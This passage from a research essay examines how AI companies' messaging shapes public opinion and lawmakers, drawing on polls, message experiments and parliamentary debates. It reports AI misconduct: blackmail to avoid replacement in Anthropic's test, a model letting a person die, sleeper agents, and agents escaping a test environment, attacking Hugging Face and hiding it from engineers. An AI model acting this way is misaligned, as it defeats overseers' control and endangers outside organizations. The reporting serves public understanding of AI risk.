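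A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. It used maximum difference scaling, in which people see four messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. The highest rank existential risk reached in any group was fourth, and only among 18- to 24-year-olds.

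The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Because there was no control group, the test shows what people find compelling, not what they believe afterwards. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The mental health score fell well below zero largely because of one odd line about AI as a therapist, and a badly written extinction message could have lowered its theme's score in the same way. But the ranking agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's, which used different methods and different people.

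Trippenbach and colleagues also note that statements by AI leaders have helped make jobs a prominent issue. If so, company messages can strengthen concern about a present harm as well as a distant one, and critics who look only at talk of extinction will miss this effect.

Their test took place before the security incidents of 2026. In July and August of that year, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions by turning a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked others, and only then discussing catastrophe. Engagious reports that this order worked with men and women of both ideologies.

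These were focus groups, so they can suggest which story works but not how many people it would persuade. In Britain, *UK Compass*, a survey with message tests, found that only one frame for AI regulation, reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green voters on the left and Reform voters on the right. That message is aimed against technology executives, so the result does not show how far people would believe messages that come from them.

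### Optimistic messages, and the experiments nobody has run

Researchers have tested optimistic messages about AI, some of which resemble the abundance frame. No published experiment seems to have varied the inevitability frame, or whether readers were told that a message came from an AI company or from someone else. Researchers have run an experiment on readers of oil companies' advertorials, so a method exists for testing corporate content.

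A 2021 experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, compared a "social progress" frame with a "Pandora's box" frame, which presented AI as a source of irreversible dangers. Participants who saw the progress frame reported more support for AI. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI saves energy and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels, another read that it uses as much energy as whole nations, and a control group read neither. The control group scored about 9 on a scale from −100 to 100 measuring belief that AI would help the environment. The optimistic text raised this belief by 21 points, and the pessimistic text lowered it by 29.

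Support for regulation changed much less. It fell by 4 points after the optimistic text, which could be chance, and rose by 5 after the pessimistic one. Beliefs about AI shifted roughly five times as far, which fits the expectation that a message has less effect at each step between a company and a law. The optimistic text also raised willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points, although the text was about energy use in buildings. Optimism about one kind of AI seems to help sell another, which gives companies enough reason to publish such texts regardless of their effect on policy.

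Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, and it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text. This result may not extend to companies, because readers can easily see that a chatbot company gains from praising AI and have no obvious reason to think a scientist does. Readers might therefore discount the company's promises. They might also trust its warnings more, since a firm that calls its own product dangerous appears to speak against its interest. A fairly cheap experiment could test both guesses.

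For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans to judge real quotations with the speakers' names removed. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned to preserve states' power to regulate AI. When shown Altman's claim that AI would make the future "vastly better than the present", 38 percent agreed and 18 percent disagreed. Respondents were evenly divided on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment.

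The comparison slightly favors the Pope, because hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, whereas Altman was making a prediction. Twice as many respondents supported his version of the abundance frame as opposed it, and 44 percent took neither side. The claim is mildly popular without his name attached, but the survey could not show whether it would remain so if attributed to "Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI."

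### Polls through autumn 2026

The longest comparable series comes from Pew, which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center question sheet, 2026). According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and again 52 percent in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 percent to 9 percent over the five years.

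The national figure has been flat since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 42 to 55 percent between 2023 and 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. A company would therefore learn little from the national figure about whether its messages worked. Overall, the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

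Trends differ on other questions. In its surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults. The surveys cover topics such as AI's overall impact and how businesses use it. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) asks respondents to choose between AI's "tremendous potential" to improve life and its "significant risks", such as job loss and data abuse. Since 2020, every age group has shifted towards choosing the risks. The pollsters' results agree for 2026, especially for young people, but less so for earlier years.

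In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two government priorities for AI. Eighty percent chose keeping "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was nearly as high among Republicans (79 percent) as among Democrats (88 percent). Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that 97 percent of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Public Citizen is an advocacy group and chose polls that support its case, but the Gallup numbers are sound.

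The wording of the questions makes these results more likely. "Data security" covers stolen bank details as well as AI systems that escape human control, and almost everyone would support some kind of rule. Questions that state a tradeoff lower the percentages but don't change the ranking. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter regulation when told it might cause the United States to lose its lead.

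The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policy options, each presented with its counterargument. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. The institute campaigns for such standards, so its choice of options deserves some suspicion. The result on the ban still bears on the inevitability frame, because someone who thought nobody could stop AI would have little reason to choose even a temporary one. Yet the same voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. Most of them want companies to keep building under rules, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want.

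Support for more AI regulation seems to have grown again in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 66 percent in October, up six points since the previous December, with 12 percent wanting less. The polling firm YouGov found 72 percent support in September 2024, but the two firms asked different people different questions, so only changes within one firm's series mean much. Navigator Research also found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though still behind inflation and the economy. Agenda-setting theory predicts this kind of change when news coverage is heavy, whoever prompted the coverage.

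Few people trust the companies to write the rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reported that 43 percent thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In an April 2025 Pew report, cited by Public Citizen, 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Navigator Research found that people would most trust independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. If the indispensability frame had persuaded many Americans, more of them would probably trust the companies.

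The danger frame matches public opinion more closely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, though they worried more about people using AI to harm others. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said its pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Both results came out within weeks of the executives' calls for a slowdown, but they also followed a summer of news about AI systems breaking into other organizations' computers, so the polls can't show which influenced opinion more.

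### Whether the polls show that the abundance frame failed

Critics often say AI companies have won over the public by promising abundance. Gallup's 80 percent figure is some evidence against this, but it doesn't conclusively refute it, because a person can believe AI will bring enormous benefits and also want strict rules, as Altman and Amodei say they do.

Expectations are a better test of the abundance frame, which is a claim about the future. In February 2026 the polling group Data for Progress found that 46 percent of voters thought AI would hurt the economy and 28 percent thought it would help. Two months earlier the gap had been only one point. Together with Pew's figures on jobs, this suggests that most Americans do not expect the widely shared wealth that the companies describe. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026),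 41 percent of employed respondents were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some hours. In Toscano and Stone's survey, only 8 percent called AI "exciting".

A defender of the critics' view could reply that opinion might have been even more hostile without the companies' messages. This is reasonable, because a campaign can succeed by slowing a decline, and polls can't show what opinion would have been without it. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Their optimistic text changed beliefs a lot but shifted support for regulation by only about 4 points on a 200-point scale. If company messages worked similarly, Americans would be gloomier about AI without them but only slightly more supportive of regulation. The experiment's text covered one topic and was attributed to a scientist or a journalist, so this estimate could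 be well off in either direction.

The reply is also weak because it fits any poll result. Under it, the messages worked if opinion improves, and kept opinion from worsening further if it declines. To test it, somebody would have to say in advance who should be less hostile. People who encounter the companies' products and publications most often would be natural candidates. Pew reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and concern has risen most in that age group since 2023. However, using ChatGPT is not the same as reading Altman's blog, and none of the pollsters asked what people had read.

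*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, suggests a different way for companies to influence the public. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation. These are correlations, but if seeing AI as a high risk does increase support for regulation, a company that warns of danger could increase that support even among people who distrust it.

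That would make the danger frame the companies' most effective message, and the largest shift in the Pew series is at least consistent with this. Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement during that period. But tens of millions of people also tried ChatGPT in the same months, which could help explain the rise.

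## Evidence on what reaches legislators and regulators

Officials can pick up a company's message before voters believe it, so researchers have also looked for an effect in news stories about regulation, interviews with policy experts and legislators' own words. They ran one experiment on legislators, which was the only one of these studies that could show cause and effect, but it did not use company material.

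### News stories about regulation

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry over the public. These range from bribery and lobbying to promoting a technology without evidence. Two people read each of 100 news articles, most of them on AI regulation, and noted every mechanism they found. After discussing their disagreements, they counted 249 instances.

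The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for the other 35. Some differences were minor, such as whether a company that broke privacy law while insisting it had complied was ignoring the law, misreading it, or both. Even so, another pair of readers could easily reach a total noticeably different from 249.

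The choice of articles probably matters more. Researchers picked 25 articles from their own reading because those articles dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the European Union's AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but in 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The true frequency of lobbying could be well above both figures, since reporters cannot see most of it.

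Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify themselves, which appeared in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 percent. None of the eleven recurring arguments they list is a warning that AI could cause catastrophe. This counts against the view of critics who think the industry fights regulation mainly by warning of AI's dangers. The people reading the articles were looking for excuses for capture, so they may have passed over warnings that seemed sincere. But the sample included the months around Britain's AI Safety Summit, when talk of catastrophe was at its height.

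Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and make no claim about what caused any rule. The difficulty of establishing cause is clear in one of their mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing". A news story may report a minister's complaint about red tape without showing whether the minister got the idea from a technology company or had held it for thirty years.

### What policy experts said

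People who work on policy can sometimes tell where an idea came from. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not invite anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

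Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy, which covers lobbying, private meetings and dinners (13), influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), and the status of executives and influence over the media (7 each). Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important.

Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" differently from McCombs and Shaw, to mean industry's influence, by any route, over which problems and solutions officials consider. Their top result is therefore not necessarily evidence that published messages shape policy. Many of their examples are things a company can do without publishing anything, such as telling officials in conversation that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China, or running workshops that define which risks count.

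Company safety policies are the clearest exception. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. One interviewee thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their own costs stay the same while rivals have to catch up.

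Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was that rules would be too weak or would never be adopted. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, and one of them said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is evidence against the claim that companies warn of danger to obtain licences that newcomers cannot afford, but it is the opinion of a small group in early 2024, before there were any federal rules to judge.

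### Counting words in legislatures

Counts of legislators' words do not depend on anyone's opinion of what matters. *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and have grown more than ninefold since 2016. But the count does not distinguish a speech about farm drones from one about human extinction. Nobody seems to publish a similar series for "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

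The closest evidence on what reaches legislators in the United States is a January 2026 blog post, *What Washington Says About AGI*. Its author used one language model to search for public statements on AI by each member of Congress and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 seemed to take AGI seriously, and about a third of those talked mainly about losing a race to China. The author warns that the scores are noisy, and a member who has said nothing in public may still have a view.

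Three of the members who came out as most concerned about safety have unusual technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. They had little need for an executive's essay to introduce them to the subject, although such essays may have influenced how soon they expected serious risks.

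Ten of the sixteen witnesses at the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 came from companies, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which also concludes that the senators largely accepted the benefits that witnesses promised. One of the largest promises, however, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor known for his warnings about AI, who told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The abundance frame therefore also reached the Senate from outside the companies. The senators chose whom to invite, so the ten industry witnesses are partly a result of attention that already existed.

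Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two senators who led those hearings, proposed a bill in 2025 that refers to artificial superintelligence. It would have the Energy Department draw up options for government control, including "potential nationalization", if tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill uses a term the companies favour, but few of them would welcome its proposal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, citing company leaders' own admissions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

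Legislators similarly use the race with China for their own purposes. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes one Republican who used it to argue for more coal and another who brought it up while Congress considered a bill to relax environmental rules for mineral refineries. Democrats used it to attack the Trump administration. More frequent use of the phrase "AI race" would show that legislators find it useful, but not that companies had changed what legislators wanted.

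Some of the growth in any fashionable AI term in the Congressional Record may come from chatbots that draft the documents members submit to it. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Record through software that detects machine-written text, and it flagged a quarter of the documents that members had submitted over the latest three months.

### Whether extinction crowded out other issues

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts individual readers, but did not test whether it distracts institutions. Policymaking after the extinction statement of May 2023 offers rough evidence that such talk did not push other issues aside. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on workers' rights, privacy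 and deepfakes.

Funding did not obviously move away from work on present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for most of the researchers and organizations working on these harms held steady or rose after that spring. Copyright may be an exception, since searches for it tended to dip when searches about existential risk were high.

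Britain's AI summit in November 2023 is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing international and domestic processes could better handle present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes work, but ministers still could not spend their time at the summit on other things.

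This evidence cannot show how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. A general rise in interest after ChatGPT could have increased attention to every AI issue and hidden some displacement of present harms. By 2026, at least, legislators were discussing more than extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House discussion in which members also asked about deepfake pornography, government workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, and energy use.

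### An experiment on state legislators

Testing whether a message causes legislators to pay attention requires randomly assigning who receives it. Schiff and Schiff (2023) did this in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails contained a narrative about AI, some contained expert information, and others only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as an economic or an ethical issue.

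The narratives engaged legislators as well as the expert information did. Schiff and Schiff also found that ethical and economic framings worked equally well. They had partly expected technical information to matter more on a subject as complex as AI. In a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), they suggest that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects help legislators learn about the subject quickly.

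This is the best evidence that an essay with a good story in it could attract a legislator's attention without any test results behind it, but it applies only indirectly to Altman's blog. The sender was a think tank. A legislator's office may be warier of an email from a company with a product to sell, or may answer it faster because the company has money and jobs to offer. Engaging with an email is also a mild form of policy attention, since an office can follow up out of curiosity and never mention AI again.

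Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when a legislator might have received few messages about AI, so an extra story probably counts for less now. Legislators may also have firmer opinions now, because AI has become more of a party issue. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a 2026 database in which Democrats mostly want more guardrails and Republicans mostly favour leaving the companies alone. Repeating the experiment today with a company's name on half of the emails would be cheap, although a company would have to agree to it.

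### One blackmail test, from a company report to the House of Lords

A single publication can be easier to trace than a frame. In May 2025 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 4, with a report that described a test of the model's behavior under pressure. In the test, the model worked at a fictional company and received emails implying that a new system would soon replace it. Other emails revealed that the person responsible for the replacement was having an affair, and in some runs the model threatened to expose the affair. News outlets, including the BBC, put the blackmail in their headlines within about a day.

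Five weeks later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the test to a House committee on competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, and that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". He then asked for stricter controls on chip exports and more federal testing of AI models.

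Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, then raised the same test. He cited Clark's newsletter, so here the message went from a channel that a company executive controls to a legislator without a reporter in between. Dunn asked whether he should be worried, and Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that developers could build such "sleeper agents" and that they were very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

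Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, cited another Anthropic experiment, published the week before, in which a model let a fictional person die to avoid being replaced. The experiment does not appear to have prompted the AGI Safety Act he was working on, which he had announced in his opening statement, before Clark spoke. His evidence in that statement was a clip from *The Matrix* and a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, neither of which was content marketing.

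The blackmail test then crossed the Atlantic. The table shows how the description changed as it passed from one speaker to another.

| Date | Speaker | How the speaker described the test | What the speaker asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | A fictional company in "an extreme experimental situation" | Chip export controls and federal testing |
| 25 June 2025 | Neal Dunn, House of Representatives | An experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail "the chief engineer" | Reassurance |
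| 8 January 2026 | Lord Goldsmith, House of Lords | An experiment that gave "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" | A ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| 29 January 2026 | Bishop of Hereford, House of Lords | "Early experimental examples of super AI" that threatened their programmers | An international moratorium |

Goldsmith's words are in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, and the bishop's are in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). The bishop's version of the story did not mention the fictional company, described several tests instead of one, and called an ordinary commercial model "super AI". He also misquoted the title of Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and cited it as if it were about putting virtue into machines.

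Legislators changed the companies' policy requests more than the facts behind them. Anthropic had not asked for a moratorium, and Clark had used the test to argue that America should win the race safely. Legislators repeated the warnings of danger but left out the claim that the companies were indispensable. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate on 29 January, quoted a warning that Amodei had published the same week, then complained that the companies had thrown caution "to the wind" and asked for an international agreement.

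Peers still gave some weight to the executives' authority. Baroness Cass told the Lords on 8 January that the executives' worry was reason enough for her and everyone else to worry. Four of the first nine peers to speak that day cited Anthropic or its staff. Carma found that Anthropic received only 4 percent of the news coverage of AI companies in 2025, so the peers had probably not learned about it from the papers alone.

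A likelier source is ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first debate, thanked it for helping him prepare his speech, and Hunt thanked it in the second. Baroness Foster also thanked it, and cited Anthropic's report of a cyberattack that its model had carried out largely by itself (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). If ControlAI supplied the quotations, then a campaign group was using a company's publications as its own information subsidy, and would have chosen what peers saw and what they should conclude from it.

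Goldsmith's reference to the blackmail test is stronger evidence of influence than any word count, because the test would not exist if Anthropic had not run it and published the result. But he would probably have made much the same speech without it, since he also cited the extinction statement and an open letter signed by Elon Musk. The test is also an unusually successful example. AI companies publish hundreds of documents that no legislator ever mentions, so a researcher who follows only the famous ones will overestimate how much of this material reaches legislators.

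Reports of real events seem to reach legislators even faster than reports of tests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model in a cyberattack against about 30 targets. An MP recounted the attack in the Commons on 10 December, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had gained access to outside organizations' systems during tests, a lawmaker called for hearings almost at once, CFO Dive reported. Representative Greg Casar also relied on the incidents in his office's *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings*. In cases like these the company's message and the event are hard to separate, because legislators were reacting to a break-in that they knew about from the company.

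### Lobbying, money and hiring

The June 2025 hearing transcript also shows that published material is only one way to reach a legislator. Dunn told Clark it was "good to see you again", and Krishnamoorthi mentioned something Clark had told him at a previous meeting. A researcher who found Anthropic's phrases in either man's speeches could not tell whether they came from the newsletter, the hearing or an earlier meeting.

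Private contact of this kind grew quickly. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. In the same year, senior European Commission members held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures come from groups that campaign against corporate influence, but they are based on public registers. Because companies also published their best-known warnings in 2023, a study that compared only published content with policy attention would attribute some of the lobbyists' influence to that content.

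Companies also hire people who know how rules get written. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Interviewees disagreed about whether such moves already mattered much in American AI policy, and several expected more of them once there were rules to interpret.

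Campaign money has grown since those interviews. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk had many reasons besides AI. Donations from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are easier to interpret because they went to a political fund set up to promote policies friendly to the AI industry. Legislators may fear that the fund will support their opponents, which gives them a reason to listen that essays can't.

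These channels probably explain more about the details of rules than published content does. A lobbyist can ask for an exemption for one company in a meeting, but an essay about the future of humanity is of little use for getting one. Published content is better suited to changing which subjects seem urgent, and the other main influence on that is events. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) attributes much of the recent concern in Congress to cyber incidents.

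Wei and colleagues write that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If their public warnings had more influence than their private requests, American policy should have moved towards stricter rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead describes a federal shift towards deregulation, even as the states passed a record number of AI bills. The change of administration in 2025 could explain the federal shift without lobbying, so the shift is weak evidence of lobbyists' influence. It is better evidence against the idea that warnings about AI's dangers had persuaded federal policymakers.

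Britain had no such change of direction, and the warnings were prominent in its Parliament. Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. In the first debate, Lord Colgrain complained that the government had still not produced the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models.

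## A case from autumn 2026: Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on his personal website in which he asked his own industry to slow down. The essay is a useful case because it has a clear date and contains specific requests to governments, and because Congress, the White House and the United Nations all took up AI safety in the following weeks. Its influence is hard to measure, however, because they had several other reasons to do so.

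If the essay influenced policy, it should have left some trace. An official might name it, repeat one of Amodei's phrases or propose something he had asked for. A repeated phrase or proposal is much weaker evidence if other people had already used the phrase or made the proposal before 12 September.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the abundance frame. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He turns to the risks in the second paragraph, and most of the argument is about them. By contrast, the executives whose 2024 essays Barkett studied admitted a problem and then made it part of an optimistic story.

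Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that since roughly that summer, he says, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

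He says he did not want a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would now be well spent.

The plan has three steps, each of which involves governments:

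1. Each company building the most advanced models gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
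3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

The table gives the main events around the essay and whatever connects each of them with it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Connection with the essay |
|---|---|---|
| May to July | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face | Amodei gives it as a reason for slowing down |
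| 28 July | 1,134 AI company employees ask Washington for tools to pace AI | Amodei signed the letter and reused its phrase |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon explains on X why he left Anthropic | Came four days before the essay |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay; Sam Altman and Elon Musk back it | Direct replies |
| 14–15 September | President Trump calls the issue a "hoax"; Speaker Mike Johnson says companies can regulate themselves | Johnson rejects a government-imposed slowdown |
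| 22 September | Trump renames AI "super intelligence" | None apparent |
| 23 September | Amodei and Altman address the UN Security Council | Amodei repeats his themes in person |
| September | The United States and China agree to a dialogue on AI | Resembles the third step |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Resembles the first step, without legal force |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General calls for a global framework | Loosely resembles the third step |
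| 30 November | Amodei publishes Part 2 | Sets out principles for legislation |

### Before the essay

The Hugging Face incident came first. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes in a Fortune commentary, *The people building the most powerful AI*, that hundreds of agents worked together to escape their testing environment (Carson, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board and tried to hide what they had done from OpenAI's engineers. By mid-September, OpenAI had published a detailed report, and METR and Redwood Research had published another.

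The incident gave Amodei a reason to write and members of Congress a reason to worry, so their concern would have risen at about the same time as his even if none of them had read the essay.

The staff letter creates a different problem, because it makes Amodei's best-known phrase nearly useless for tracing influence. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei, two of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

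A senator who talked about pacing the frontier in October could have got the phrase from the letter, from news reports about it or from one of its signatories. The letter also asked for international work before the essay did. But Stan points out that the letter only asked the government to make sure that slowing down was an option, and did not call for anyone to slow down yet. Amodei added the demand to slow down now and a detailed plan for embedded evaluators, so "employee-like access" is a better phrase to search for than "pace the frontier".

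Coxon's resignation matters most for Congress. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, wrote on 8 September that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on the reaction in Congress on the morning of 11 September, a day before Amodei published.

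Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had already called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which went well beyond what Amodei was about to ask for.

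A researcher who counted statements in Congress from 12 September onwards would find a great many and could easily credit the essay, but starting the count on 8 September would give a very different impression of its influence. Amodei may even have been responding to the alarm in Congress, in which case legislators also influenced the company.

Solender's report does contain a sign that earlier company messages had reached legislators. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated" but that Johnson did not care. He could say this before the essay existed because companies had been publicly asking for rules for years. A senior Democrat who spoke anonymously said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

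### The first five days

Altman and Musk replied within hours. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported their support by lunchtime in California. The technology press followed the next day with *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Both headlines focus on the agreement between rivals, which was probably bigger news than the plan itself.

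OpenAI's reply is the clearest effect in this case. By Carson's account, Altman joined Amodei that weekend in agreeing to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The proposal, the timing and the wording all match. But this is an effect on a competitor rather than on public narratives, and the two companies may have discussed the idea beforehand, since both had endorsed the July letter.

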